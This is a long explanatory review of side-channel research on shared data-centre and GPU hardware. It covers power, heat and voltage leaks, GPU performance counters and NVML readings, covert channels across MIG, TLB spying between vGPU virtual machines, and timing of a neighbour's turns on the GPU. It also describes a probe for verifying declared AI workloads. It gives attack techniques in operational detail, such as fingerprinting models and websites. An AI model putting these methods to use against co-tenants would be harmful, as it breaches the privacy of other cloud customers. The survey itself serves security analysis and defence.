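Customers in the same building can share wiring and air even when they don't share a computer. Research on this concerns colocation data centres, where customers bring their own servers and the operator supplies power and cooling. The operator often sells more power capacity than it has, assuming that customers won't all peak together. A malicious customer who knew when the others were busy could raise its own consumption at that moment and overload the supply. To find out whether an attacker could time this, researchers tried to measure the other customers' power use rather than identify the programs they ran.

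*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) estimates other customers' power load from the heat of their servers. Some of the hot air leaving one customer's servers drifts a few metres and enters another's. In experiments with recorded power traces, an attacker that measured the temperature at its own server inlets and had a model of the airflow caught 54% of the opportunities for an overload, and about half of its attacks were well timed. The heat can take a minute or more to arrive, so the method can follow only slow changes.

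Voltage proved faster. The voltage that reaches a customer's server is roughly

$$V = V_{\text{supply}} - R\,(I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_n)$$

where $R$ is the resistance of the shared line and $I_1$ to $I_n$ are the currents drawn by all the servers on it. It looks as if an attacker could just measure $V$ and work out the total. But $V_{\text{supply}}$ wanders by as much as five volts, while changes in the neighbours' load move the voltage by only a few millivolts.

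Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, tracked servers' power use through a high-frequency ripple on the power line. The ripple comes from a circuit in each server's power supply that switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second. It grows as the server draws more power, and it is easy to separate from the slow drift of the supply voltage. Different models of power supply switch at slightly different frequencies, which let the researchers follow three simulated customers separately in a 12-hour test with 13 servers. The correlations between ripple and actual power for the three customers were 0.90, 0.97 and 0.98. The researchers analysed the signal one second at a time, which is enough to see when a customer gets busy. The method gives only the shape of the power curve, not the number of watts.

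The test used an oscilloscope connected to the power distribution unit in a university server room. Islam and Ren suggest that a real attacker could hide a small voltage converter inside a server's power supply before moving the server into the building. A cloud tenant can't do this because the provider owns the servers. Islam and Ren state in their conference slides, ["This talk is not about cloud data centers"](#).

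If a cloud provider rents space in a colocation building, a neighbouring customer could monitor electrical or thermal signals from its racks. Those signals would normally reflect the combined load of many cloud tenants, though, so the neighbour would struggle to pick out a single tenant, such as a clinic.

Voltage signals can travel outside the building. In *Rented Oscillations* (2026), researchers raised and lowered the load on several CPU nodes of a large supercomputer once a second. They measured a 0.2-volt oscillation in the mains voltage at their laboratory, which was about a kilometre away and drew power through the same substation. This again required the researchers to measure voltage and control the load.

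### What a probe on the GPU's supply can reveal

A measurement close to the GPU is far more informative. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to the auxiliary power supply of an H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The probe, a coil that picks up the magnetic field around a wire, took about 200,000 samples a second. If the clinic's model wrote a token every 55 milliseconds, the probe would take about 11,000 samples per token, compared with less than one in the Energon study's telemetry traces.

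The purpose was to check whether a GPU's operator runs only the work it has declared, as an international agreement on AI might require. Kimpson trained a detector on three permitted activities: idling, reading prompts and generating tokens. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time.

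When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the detector's training data, the detector flagged every window of it as unfamiliar. The current therefore differs between processing a prompt and generating an answer. Someone with a probe could plausibly time the two phases and estimate the lengths of a clinic's prompts and answers, at least on a server handling one request at a time. Kimpson did not try this, and the experiment used a single small model with 168 million parameters.

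Other tests ran training and inference as two time-sliced processes on the same card. The detector flagged every window, so the probe can reveal that a second job is running. But like the card's own sensor, the probe measures only the total, and the detector could not tell training from other undeclared work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used the same kind of probe on 17 models at about 10 million samples a second. According to Kimpson, its classifier separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families.

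Current traces also change from day to day. A detector trained on a few minutes of token generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run, but 29% of token generation recorded on other days. An attacker trying to fingerprint a model this way would probably need reference recordings from several days, preferably from the victim's own card.

None of this helps a remote tenant, because somebody has to open the server and clamp the coil around a cable. In Kimpson's scenario, the inspector owns the probe, and the operator controls the software but cannot touch the probe. A cloud tenant is in much the same position as that operator, with even less control. The provider or a technician could install a probe, and Amodo Design, which hosted the H200, offers GPUs with such instruments to security researchers. An ordinary tenant would see the trace only if the provider shared it. *Exploiting HDMI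 and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) found that a GPU's power use leaves traces at display and USB ports on the same power source, but an attacker would still have to measure them at the machine.

### Could a GPU tenant use throttling instead?

The FPGA results don't carry over directly to GPUs. A GPU tenant chooses which instructions to run but cannot rearrange the circuits, so the tenant cannot build a ring oscillator. Giechaskiel and colleagues describe the voltage changes their receivers detected as imperceptible to fixed chips such as CPUs and GPUs.

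A GPU program can still measure its own speed, and that speed depends partly on how much power everybody else uses. A card at its power limit lowers its clock frequency, so a calculation that needs a fixed number of clock cycles, $N$, takes longer:

$$t = \frac{N}{f}$$

During one long matrix multiplication, an H100's clock speed ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz. A calculation that takes 1 millisecond at the highest speed takes about 1.3 milliseconds at the lowest. That difference is easy to time without access to any sensor, and is far larger than the differences Gu and colleagues worked with.

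MIG does not prevent this kind of interference. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) reports that seven MIG instances running together can exceed a 700-watt limit and force the GPU to lower its clock speeds. The paper describes the shared power delivery as a side channel for interference, but it is a performance study and does not demonstrate an attack.

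An observer using throttling to spy on a neighbour may see no change in the clock while the card is below its power limit. At the limit, the observer learns that the card is drawing too much power but not which tenant is responsible. *Mosaic* (2026), a study of GPU sharing, found that throttling was relatively infrequent and varied between GPU generations and systems. An observer could run heavy work to keep the card near its limit, but a tenant with a seventh of the card can add only a limited load, and that load would also affect the measurement.

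*Hot Pixels* (2023) showed that a web page on a personal device could detect throttling by timing its own work, and used this to steal pixels and browsing history in Chrome and Safari. The attack crossed the boundary between websites, and the attacker could make the browser repeat a chosen operation many times. A co-tenant in a cloud usually has no such control over the victim.

No published experiment appears to show one GPU tenant inferring another's work from core-clock throttling. The closest demonstration is *Veiled Pathways*, which used changes in the memory clock and built channels across MIG instances.

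## Performance counters, memory clocks and video engines

If the driver reports a GPU's clock speed, a tenant can detect changes in it without timing anything. NVIDIA's drivers can also report the load on the video engines and the traffic on the PCIe bus, and they give developers access to performance counters. Researchers showed in 2018 that one program could spy on another through the counters and the driver's reading of memory use. NVIDIA then closed the counters to ordinary users but left most of the other readings open.

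### The 2018 attacks

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) built what they believe were the first general side-channel attacks between two programs on one GPU. They confirmed the leaks on three NVIDIA cards of different generations and reported detailed results for one, the consumer GTX 745. The spy program ran without administrator rights.

Some of their attacks used the amount of free GPU memory, which any program can read from the driver. A browser reserves GPU memory for the objects it draws, so each web page produces its own series of allocations. The spy checked the figure about 16,000 times a second while the browser opened the front pages of 200 popular websites, ten times each. A classifier then identified the sites with 90% precision. This result depended on a Chrome setting, off by default, that made the GPU do more of the drawing. With the default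 settings, precision fell to 59%.

The same reading revealed when somebody typed a password. Chrome redrew Facebook's login box about every 600 milliseconds, presumably to make the cursor blink, and also immediately after each key press. Each redraw used 1,024 KB of memory. The spy could therefore count the characters and time the gaps between them, with a typical error of about 6 milliseconds over 250 key presses. Earlier research had found that such timings help narrow down which keys somebody pressed, though they don't reveal the password itself.

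The GPU shows each program only the performance counters for its own kernels, but a co-tenant's work changes those counters too. When the victim's program pushes the spy's data out of a cache, for example, the spy's count of cache misses goes up. With counters like these, a spy could identify the 200 websites with 93% precision, or 91% with Chrome's default settings.

The attack on a neural network also used counters. The victim was a small training program from a benchmark suite, running alongside the spy on the same GPU. A classifier estimated the number of neurons in the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536, with an F1 score of 86.6%. The attack recovered only this one number, for one simple program whose possible sizes the classifier had already seen, though Naghibijouybari and colleagues describe it as recovering the network's internal structure.

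The paper presents the neural-network attack as a cloud threat and assumes that the attacker has already reached the victim's GPU. Its tests used ordinary processes with no hypervisor between them.

They also tested two ways of making memory readings less useful to an attacker, using 50 websites. Limiting how often a program could query memory use helped only partly, since precision was still about 40% under an aggressive limit. Rounding the readings to steps of 8 MB worked much better, reducing precision to about 7%. Steps of 4 MB combined with a rate limit reduced it to almost 4%, compared with 2% for guessing. They expected similar limits to work for the performance counters but didn't test them.

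### NVIDIA's restriction and how a virtual machine gets around it

In its response to the paper, NVIDIA (2018) rated the problem low severity, at 2.2 out of 10, and promised a new driver. According to the US government's vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, an attacker needs local access to the machine. That is an obstacle on a private workstation, but a cloud tenant gets much the same access by renting a share of the GPU.

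NVIDIA introduced the restriction in early 2019 with driver versions 418.43 for Linux and 419.17 for Windows. According to its help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, only administrators can read the counters unless an administrator gives other users access. With the default settings, ordinary users can therefore no longer carry out the 2018 counter attacks. The restriction doesn't cover the memory reading.

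The driver enforces this rule, so the rule is only as strong as the provider's control over the driver. When tenants run containers on a shared host, the provider controls the driver. An administrator inside a container isn't automatically an administrator of the host, and according to NVIDIA's page, profiling in a container works only if the operator enables it on the host or starts the container with extra privileges. In a VM, the tenant is the administrator and usually installs the driver.

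In *Leaky DNN* (2020), the attacker regained access to the counters by running an older driver, from before the restriction, inside their own VM. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes the setting as VMs that take turns on one GPU. Each time the GPU switches programs, the new program has extra work to do, such as reloading data that the other one displaced. This extra work shows up in the attacker's counters and depends on what the victim was doing.

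Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, summarise how the attack used these penalties to infer a neural network's structure. The spy launched several lightweight kernels at once, which slowed the victim and gave the spy more samples for each layer. Classifiers designed for sequences then estimated each layer's type and details such as its number of neurons or filters. The researchers used common design rules, such as that pooling layers usually follow convolution layers, to correct some of the mistakes. They reconstructed well-known image-recognition networks, including ZFNet and VGG16. This came much closer to recovering a network's structure than the 2018 result did, though ZFNet and VGG16 both have simple, regular layouts.

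A tenant with full control of a VM may not need an old driver, because NVIDIA's restriction exempts administrators. The cloud provider Crusoe's guide, *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, explains how to lift the restriction on an H100 from inside the VM. Lifting it is reasonable when the customer has the whole GPU, although counters for the links between GPUs can still reveal other tenants' traffic. *NVBleed* (2025) treats the restriction as optional, because large clouds let tenants install any driver.

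A setting inside a VM can protect the VM's owner from its other users, but it can't protect co-tenants from the owner. To protect co-tenants, the provider needs a check that the tenant can't replace, such as one in the hypervisor or the GPU. NVIDIA's vGPU software already withholds power and temperature readings from guests in this way. However, NVIDIA's *Special Configurations* confirms that the company's profiling tools support vGPUs, so virtualisation alone may not hide the performance counters.

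Starting with the 610 series, NVIDIA's Linux drivers let an operator grant a user separate permissions to profile only their own programs, profile the whole device, or collect hardware traces. Even the first permission is risky, because the spy programs in the 2018 attacks read only their own counters. An operator who shares a GPU between customers would be wise to refuse all three. The older setting remains in force for now, and if it opens the counters to everybody, the new permissions have no effect.

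### Signals from outside the processor cores

By 2024, attackers without administrator rights needed alternatives to performance counters. *Veiled Pathways* examines parts of the GPU outside the processor cores and caches, and identifies four new sources of leakage: the memory clock and the utilisation of the video encoder, the video decoder and the JPEG engine. The researchers read all four through NVML, without administrator rights, on a consumer RTX 3080 and an 80 GB A100.

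The paper demonstrates the four channels under MPS and describes this as bypassing MPS's isolation, but MPS never isolated unrelated tenants well. Only the paper's PCIe channel worked between MIG instances.

A GPU's memory has a separate clock from its processor cores. On an idle RTX 3080, the memory clock runs at 405 MHz. As soon as any program launches a kernel, even an empty one, the frequency jumps to 9,251 MHz under MPS and stays there until some time after the kernel finishes. All the memory on the card shares this clock, so another user can tell that somebody has launched work by reading the frequency, without running anything on the GPU.

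The sender in the covert channel encoded numbers in how long it kept the clock high. The channel carried 0.5 bits per second, so a three-letter word in a 7-bit code would take about 42 seconds. This rate is still five times the one the paper quotes for an earlier channel based on the processor clock. The researchers found fewer errors with longer intervals but don't give an error rate.

Hiding the frequency reading would probably stop this channel. A spy could still try to measure the memory's speed directly, but the spy's own kernel would raise the clock and spoil the measurement. Dividing the memory among tenants wouldn't stop the channel, because they would all still share the same clock.

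The paper includes no side-channel attack based on the memory clock, and such an attack would reveal little on a busy server, because one active tenant keeps the clock high for everybody. The experiment used only the consumer card. NVIDIA says all the compute instances on a GPU share the same clock frequencies, which suggests that MIG wouldn't hide a frequency change. But nobody appears to have tested whether the memory clock on an A100 or H100 gives a usable signal.

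**The video encoder and decoder.** Programs under MPS share both engines, and NVML reports how busy each one is. If one user's program encodes a video, another user sees the encoder's utilisation rise. Encoding a large video kept it at 100%, for a time proportional to

$$\text{frame rate} \times \text{length} \times \text{width} \times \text{height}$$

where the length is in seconds and the width and height are in pixels. Doubling both dimensions of a video therefore makes the encoder busy for four times as long.

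One user's encoding job also slows another's. When the researchers started two identical jobs together, each took about twice as long as it would have alone. A spy who couldn't read the utilisation figure might still notice this slowdown by encoding a video. The covert channel used only the utilisation figure and reached 0.5 bits per second. A similar channel through the decoder reached 2 bits per second.

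The paper's best-developed side channel on the consumer card used the video decoder. Many websites play videos automatically, and the load on the decoder depends on each video's resolution, frame rate and compression format. The researchers visited 40 popular websites 15 times each in Chrome on Windows 11, and recorded the decoder's utilisation five times a second for a minute. A classifier identified the site with 89.17% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

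Rate limits had already performed poorly against the memory reading in 2018, and they would do even less here because this attack needs so few readings. The researchers also repeated the 2018 memory attack on their 40 websites and got 93.0% accuracy, which shows that it still worked after NVIDIA restricted the counters. Combining the two signals raised accuracy to 98.3%.

In one example, the decoder trace gave a rough idea of what a person was reading on LinkedIn, where the feed mixes text with videos that play only while on screen. A long gap between two bursts of decoding meant the user had stayed on the text between the two videos. The paper gives one such trace and no accuracy figure.

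Some data-centre cards, including the A100 and H100, have a separate engine for decoding JPEG images. A program that trains an image-recognition model may use it to decode each batch of pictures before the processor cores do the training calculations. These calculations take longer for a larger model, so the engine decodes pictures less often. On the A100, the engine was busiest when the victim trained AlexNet, a small network, and its utilisation fell as the number of layers increased.

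The engine's activity also revealed how long each pass through the training data took. The victim tested its model after every pass, and testing requires less calculation per image than training, so the engine got busier during each test. The attacker could measure the time between these peaks. The paper shows these patterns in graphs but doesn't report how often an attacker would identify the model correctly. All the models trained on the same images, and a different dataset, larger images or slower storage could change the level of activity for the same model.

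### How MIG instances share the PCIe bus

The researchers divided the A100 into seven MIG instances and timed copies from the CPU's memory to one of them, first alone and then while other instances did the same. The delay grew roughly in line with the number of instances copying. Each instance has its own copy engine, but all the engines send data over the same PCIe link, and MIG doesn't reserve a fixed share of it for any instance. NVIDIA's promise that one client "cannot impact the work" of another therefore doesn't hold for these transfers.

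The covert channel used this delay. One instance copied data to send a 1 and paused to send a 0, while the other timed its own copies. The researchers tried three speeds:

| Raw rate | Error rate | Capacity after errors |
|---|---|---|
| 93 bits/s | 2.2% | About 79 bits/s |
| 1,500 bits/s | 3.1% | About 1,200 bits/s |
| 6,800 bits/s | 3.3% | About 5,400 bits/s |

The capacities come from the formula for independent, symmetric errors. Even at its slowest setting, this channel was more than 40 times as fast as any other in the paper, and it was the only one for which the researchers published error rates. The receiver needs only a clock and permission to copy its own data, so removing access to telemetry wouldn't stop it.

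In their side-channel attack across MIG, the spy read the PCIe traffic from NVML every 20 milliseconds instead of timing copies. The victim ran one of 12 language models in another instance and kept some of the model's weights in the CPU's memory, sending them to the GPU as needed. This technique, called weight offloading, lets people run models that are too large for their share of GPU memory. The pattern of transfers depends on the sizes of the model's layers and on which weights stay on the GPU. The researchers recorded 60 runs of each model, and a classifier identified the model with 93.75% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing.

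This side channel works between MIG instances, but only if the victim uses weight offloading. The 12 models included BERT, GPT-2 and the smallest T5, and all of them would probably fit in the smallest instance on this A100. If the clinic's model fits in GPU memory, its weights cross the bus once, and the traffic after that is mostly short pieces of text. The result doesn't show that a spy could recognise the model from this much smaller traffic. Someone who runs a large model with offloading has more reason to worry, though that model may not be on the attacker's list.

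The tests used two instances on one host, without virtual machines. A hypervisor can refuse to pass on the PCIe traffic reading, which would stop the model-identification attack as tested, but doing so would not remove the PCIe delay that carried the covert channel.

### What ordinary users can still read

The paper's tests used driver versions 530 and 535. NVIDIA acknowledged the researchers' report in February 2024, but the paper mentions no fix. NVIDIA's current help page for the 610 series still lists only performance counters and hardware traces as restricted, not memory use, clocks, engine utilisation or PCIe traffic. Ordinary programs that share a driver can therefore probably still read those last four, although the published attacks don't confirm this for the newest versions.

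| Reading | Ordinary programs under one driver | VM with a vGPU |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Closed by default since 2019 | Profiling is supported; access depends on the provider |
| Memory in use | Whole card, in the 2024 tests | Own VM only |
| Memory clock | Whole card, in the 2024 tests | Not available |
| Video encoder and decoder load | Whole card, in the 2024 tests | Own VM only |
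| JPEG engine load | Whole card, in the 2024 tests | Not available |
| PCIe traffic | Readable in the 2024 tests, including from another MIG instance | Not available |

The vGPU column follows NVIDIA's 2026 guide. No published attack uses the four new signals in a VM with a vGPU.

MIG without virtual machines falls in between. MIG gives instances their own video and JPEG engines where the hardware has enough of them, and NVIDIA disables the standard utilisation queries for the whole card. Both should make the engine attacks harder. However, the PCIe reading leaked between instances on the A100, so a provider running containers this way should check whether its current driver still allows that.

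Even fewer of these channels apply to data-centre hardware. The paper lists the encoder channel only for desktop cards and demonstrates the memory-clock channel only on the RTX 3080. The decoder and JPEG engine are more relevant to cloud GPUs, but only if the victim processes video or images. If the clinic trained a model on scans stored as JPEGs, the JPEG engine could reveal how long each pass through the scans took. A language model that handles only text doesn't use either engine.

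If the stranger shares a driver with the clinic and can see the card's total memory use, they could still get some idea of how large the clinic's language model is. But many programs for serving language models reserve most of the available memory when they start, whatever the size of the model, which makes the total less informative.

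## Virtual machines that take turns on one GPU

A VM with a time-sliced vGPU cannot get most of the readings described so far, so a stranger who wants to watch the clinic from a neighbouring VM has to measure something directly. Jin and colleagues measured what one VM's work leaves behind in the GPU's last-level TLB. From inside one VM, they identified websites open in another and located a hidden player in a video game.

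This is the clearest published test of whether NVIDIA's vGPU isolates VMs from each other, and information leaked between them. The researchers attacked only VMs on their own server and assumed that the attacker already shared a GPU with the victim.

### How a spy reads the TLB

An A10's last-level TLB has 2,048 entries, arranged in 256 sets of eight. A memory address determines which set stores its translation.

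To use Prime+Probe here, the spy first fills every set with its own translations. When the victim's program needs a translation that isn't in the TLB, the GPU stores it in one of the sets and discards the least recently used entry, which at first is one of the spy's. After the victim's turn, the spy times each set, and those that have lost entries respond more slowly. The spy ends up with 256 numbers that show roughly how the victim's memory use was spread across the sets, but not what that memory contained.

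Researchers had used GPU TLBs this way before, but in easier conditions. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes a covert channel through the last-level TLB of a GTX 1080 Ti that reached 81,000 bits per second under MPS, where both programs run at the same time. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, a study of MIG, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) worked out how NVIDIA's TLBs assign addresses to sets. Jin and colleagues used the tools from that study to map the A10.

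VMs on a vGPU never run at the same time, so the spy gets only one reading per turn, after the victim has stopped. That reading combines everything the victim did in about two milliseconds and doesn't show the order of events. The spy needs only about 0.1 milliseconds to take a reading and refill the TLB, which fits easily into its own turn. The experiments produced roughly 330 readings a second, compared with seven a second in the Energon study's power traces.

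Memory was a bigger obstacle. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose computing on its GPUs, normally gives programs memory in 2 MB pages. One TLB entry covers 16 neighbouring pages, or 32 MB. To reach the last-level TLB, the spy also has to push its own translations out of a smaller TLB that the GPU checks first, which has 128 sets of eight entries. Covering that smaller TLB takes

$$32\ \text{MB} \times 8 \times 128 = 32\ \text{GB}$$

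of addresses, and covering the last level takes 64 GB. A whole A10 has only 24 GB of memory, and a tenant usually gets between 4 and 12 GB. Jin and colleagues removed this obstacle by obtaining memory through a graphics interface, which uses 64 KB pages and so reduces the two requirements to 1 GB and 2 GB.

Some victims use too much memory to leave a clear pattern. A game, for example, can touch nearly every set in a single turn, so knowing only whether the victim used a set reveals little. The researchers instead estimated how many of the eight entries in each set the victim had displaced, since the delay grows roughly in line with that number. They calibrated the delays with a test program that displaced a known number of entries.

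The state of the GPU's L2 cache also affected the delays. With the same eight entries displaced, the measured time had a standard deviation of 2,845 clock cycles. When the spy cleared the cache before each of the victim's turns, the standard deviation fell to 157 cycles.

Virtualisation made the attack easier in one respect. On an ordinary GPU, a program can receive different virtual addresses each time it starts, which changes the sets it uses. On the vGPUs the researchers tested, each program received the same addresses every time, even with address randomisation switched on, so the same work tended to leave the same pattern.

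### Finding a hidden player

The first case study used Counter-Strike 2, an online shooting game in which players often hide behind walls to ambush opponents. The victim played in a Windows 11 VM, much as a customer of a cloud gaming service would. The attacker was an opponent in the same match who also controlled an Ubuntu VM on the victim's GPU and used it only for spying.

The researchers ran both VMs on a Dell server with one A10. Each VM had an 8 GB vGPU, the size Azure sells, and the server used the default scheduling policy and an October 2024 version of NVIDIA's vGPU software.

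The attacker could fairly easily tell whether the victim's character was moving. When the character moves, the GPU has to draw new scenery, so the victim's program displaces more TLB entries. The difference shows clearly in traces of about 1.5 seconds, though the paper gives no accuracy figure.

Finding the victim's hiding place was harder. The attacker's character moved behind the wall in front of a suspected hiding place, within the victim's field of view but out of sight. The game's server still sends the victim's VM data about a character there, but the current version of the game avoids drawing characters the player can't see. The raw traces looked much the same whether or not anybody was behind the wall.

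Jin and colleagues found a small difference when they counted how often particular sets lost a particular number of entries, usually four or five, over five seconds. They suspect that the game runs a short calculation to check whether the hidden character is visible, but they didn't confirm this.

They tested six possible hiding places on each of four maps, with the victim in one of them. For each place, they compared a recording made as the attacker approached with one made in the victim's presumed field of view, and scored the difference. On three maps, the correct place scored between 0.126 and 0.157, and no wrong place scored above 0.024. On the fourth map, the correct place scored 0.062, and the highest wrong score was 0.008.

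The attack found the victim on all four maps, by a wide margin each time. But the test covered only four hidden players, and the paper reports one score per hiding place rather than an error rate over many games. The researchers also had to study each map in advance to choose the most informative TLB sets and a threshold. These choices still worked in later rounds, after restarts and on a second Windows 11 VM.

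The attacker could make the victim's GPU do slightly different work at a chosen moment, an advantage that a passive observer lacks. A stranger who could send requests to the clinic's model might have similar control, although no published experiment has tried this through the TLB.

### Identifying websites on a virtual desktop

The second case study covers virtual desktops, which some companies give their staff. These desktops run in a data centre and use a vGPU to draw the screen. Jin and colleagues recorded TLB readings while the Edge browser visited 100 popular websites, including banks, news sites and health agencies. Each recording contained 1,000 readings and lasted about three seconds.

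The researchers trained a classifier on recordings made with their own VM standing in for the victim's. The paper reports 100 recordings of each of the 100 sites, which would be 10,000, but it gives the total as 5,000, so the size of the training set is unclear. They tested the classifier on 2,000 further recordings, 20 of each site, from a separate victim VM.

The classifier identified the correct site 91% of the time on average, compared with 1% for random guessing. It was right every time for 44 sites and at least 90% of the time for another 31. For the two worst sites it was right 45% of the time. Many of the mistakes involved similar sites, such as outlook.com and live.com, which both belong to Microsoft.

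Accuracy within the training recordings was 92.3%, so moving to a different VM made little difference. An attacker could therefore prepare on a rented VM without access to the victim's. However, the two VMs were very similar, both running Windows 11 and Edge on the same server, and the researchers did not test other browsers or websites outside the list.

### Noise in real clouds and NVIDIA's reply

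An A10 divided into 8 GB portions has room for three VMs, but neither case study reports a test with a third VM busy on the card. A busy third VM could be a serious problem for the spy, because the TLB readings show how many entries have disappeared but not which VM displaced them.

Jin and colleagues argue that GPUs in real clouds have little background activity, because GPU VMs are expensive, so providers put few of them on one card and customers tend to shut them down when they finish. The researchers recorded TLB activity from VMs they rented in two Azure zones and two Alibaba Cloud regions, and found very little. This suggests that a spy would often face little background noise, but would also often have nobody to watch. The researchers confirmed that the memory technique works on Azure, Vultr and Alibaba Cloud, but they didn't spy on a victim in any of them.

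The results also don't show that a spy could identify the clinic's language model. Both victims were drawing graphics, which uses 64 KB pages and puts heavy pressure on the TLB. A language model running under CUDA would normally use 2 MB pages. Even if it filled an 8 GB vGPU, it would need only about 256 TLB entries, an eighth of the last-level TLB. The same amount of memory in 64 KB pages would need about 8,000. The model's trace would therefore be much coarser. It might still reveal roughly how much memory the model used in each turn, but confirming this would need a separate experiment.

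The researchers gave NVIDIA their findings and a working demonstration. NVIDIA first asked them not to publish, then lifted that restriction on 21 March 2025 after deciding that the issue is not a bug. It also told them that newer GPU architectures will isolate TLBs better, but the paper doesn't name them.

That reply fits NVIDIA's description of what a time-sliced vGPU protects, which covers memory and faults but not timing. But it leaves customers on A10s without a fix from NVIDIA. NVIDIA could in principle change its vGPU software to empty the TLB after every turn, which Jin and colleagues describe as the most direct way to stop the attack on existing cards. Every VM would then have to look up its translations again at the start of each turn. Jin and colleagues expect this to be too slow for production use, though they didn't measure the slowdown.

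### Earlier attacks between virtual machines

In 2019, Liu, Wei and colleagues inferred one VM's GPU activity from another VM in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*. Jin and colleagues are therefore wrong to call their own attacks the first between VMs on virtualised GPUs. Their abstract makes a narrower claim, that they know of no earlier side-channel attack on virtualised GPUs in the cloud.

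The experiment used hardware very different from a cloud server's: the HD 530, a small GPU built into an Intel desktop processor. Intel's virtualisation software, GVT-g, divided the GPU between two VMs. The spy repeatedly timed a short program that read a number from memory, squared it and wrote it back. Each run took longer when the victim was busy.

For each activity, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 sequences of 1,000 timings. They trained several classifiers on 80% of the sequences and tested them on the rest. The best classifiers achieved an F1 score of 0.95 at distinguishing between an idle desktop, a 4K YouTube video and a game. Two classifiers also identified without error which of five image-recognition models the victim was running. This task was easier than it sounds because there were few models to choose from and they differed considerably in how heavily they used the GPU.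 The test recordings also came from the same collection as the training recordings.

Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to competition for memory and processing units. But VMs under GVT-g also take turns. According to *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026), two VMs with equal priority each get up to 50 milliseconds of GPU time in every 100, so the spy probably spent much of the delay waiting for the victim's turn to end. The victim's work on the CPU could also have slowed the spy, because the HD 530 uses the computer's main memory.

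| | Liu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Intel HD 530, built into a desktop processor | NVIDIA A10, a data-centre card |
| Virtualisation | Intel GVT-g, two VMs | NVIDIA vGPU, VMs with a third of the card each |
| Signal | Run time of a small test program | Displaced entries in the last-level TLB |
| Victim's work | Three activities; five image-recognition models | Counter-Strike 2; 100 websites |
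| Best result | F1 of 0.95 for activities; 100% for models | Four of four hidden players; 91% for websites |
| Training and test data | From the same VM | From different VMs for the websites |
| Attack on a public cloud | No | No |

The narrower claim about cloud settings is more defensible, since several clouds offer the A10 and NVIDIA's vGPU software. However, *Leaky DNN* (2020) had already described an attack between VMs sharing an NVIDIA GPU, using performance counters and an old driver. The paper by Jin and colleagues cites neither of these earlier studies. Its attack appears to be new in that it exploits a hardware component of the GPU, the TLB, on a vGPU setup that matches a commercial one, and needs no performance counters.

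### Timing a neighbour's turns

If Liu and colleagues were mostly measuring waiting time, their attack was a rough version of TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, which Kim and colleagues later designed to measure how long a neighbouring virtual machine's turns on the GPU last. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH doesn't use caches, TLBs or any other shared memory.

The attack works because NVIDIA's default scheduler sets a maximum turn but no minimum. The spy launches a GPU kernel that does nothing useful but lasts slightly longer than the maximum turn. The scheduler has to interrupt it once, the neighbour runs, and then the spy's kernel finishes. The total time is

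$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{spy}} + t_{\text{neighbour}} + t_{\text{switch}}$$

where $t_{\text{spy}}$ is the kernel's running time on an idle GPU and $t_{\text{switch}}$ is the overhead of measurement and switching, about 0.2 milliseconds. If the kernel takes 2.5 milliseconds alone and 3.2 milliseconds with a neighbour, then the neighbour's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. By repeating this, the spy gets a series of turn lengths that changes with the neighbour's work.

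Kim and colleagues ran these tests on three consumer cards (RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090). The spy and the victim ran as ordinary programs under one driver, not in separate VMs, so the results don't show that the attack crosses a hypervisor.

In the first test, the victim trained one of 20 known image-recognition models. The spy recorded one full pass through 4,000 training images and had to identify the model. The average F1 score was 94.4%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. It was 94.8% when the victim used the same images the attacker had used to prepare, and 94.0% with different images, so the classifier didn't depend on the particular images. The test covered only training, which repeats the same steps for a long time, and not models answering requests, as the clinic's does.

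In the second test, the victim opened one of 200 websites in Chrome. Accuracy was 92.11% under default scheduling and 93.56% under MPS, an average of 92.84%. MPS made little difference because it doesn't support the graphics interface that Chrome used, so the browser and the spy still took turns.

The researchers recorded each website over about four days and kept normal network delays, but they trained and tested the classifier on different parts of the same collection. Jin and colleagues tested their website classifier on recordings from a separate VM, which is a slightly harder task.

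Background work weakened the attack considerably. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues repeated the model test with one, two or three other programs running. They varied the number both when the attacker was preparing and during the attack itself:

| Background programs while preparing | F1 score with one during the attack | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
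| Two | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| Three | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The attack averaged about 86% when the number of background programs stayed the same between preparation and attack. Its worst result, 50.2%, came when the attacker had prepared with one background program and then faced three, but this was still ten times better than guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check the number of active programs with nvidia-smi and adapt. That might work under a shared driver, but an attacker in a VM with a vGPU can't see the other VMs' programs. All the background programs were copies of the same benchmark, so a real mixture of customers' programs could be harder to deal with.

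NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. It replied that such side channels are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance, and advised customers with highly sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing.

Tenants in commercial clouds can already measure the gaps between their own VM's turns, which reflect how long other VMs' turns last. Jin and colleagues did this on Azure and Vultr to find out which scheduling policy the providers used, and the gaps varied substantially. No published study has used these gaps to identify what another VM is running. On the A10, turns rarely lasted less than a millisecond, which would leave less variation for a classifier to learn from than Kim and colleagues had. With three VMs on a card, each gap would also combine two neighbours' turns.

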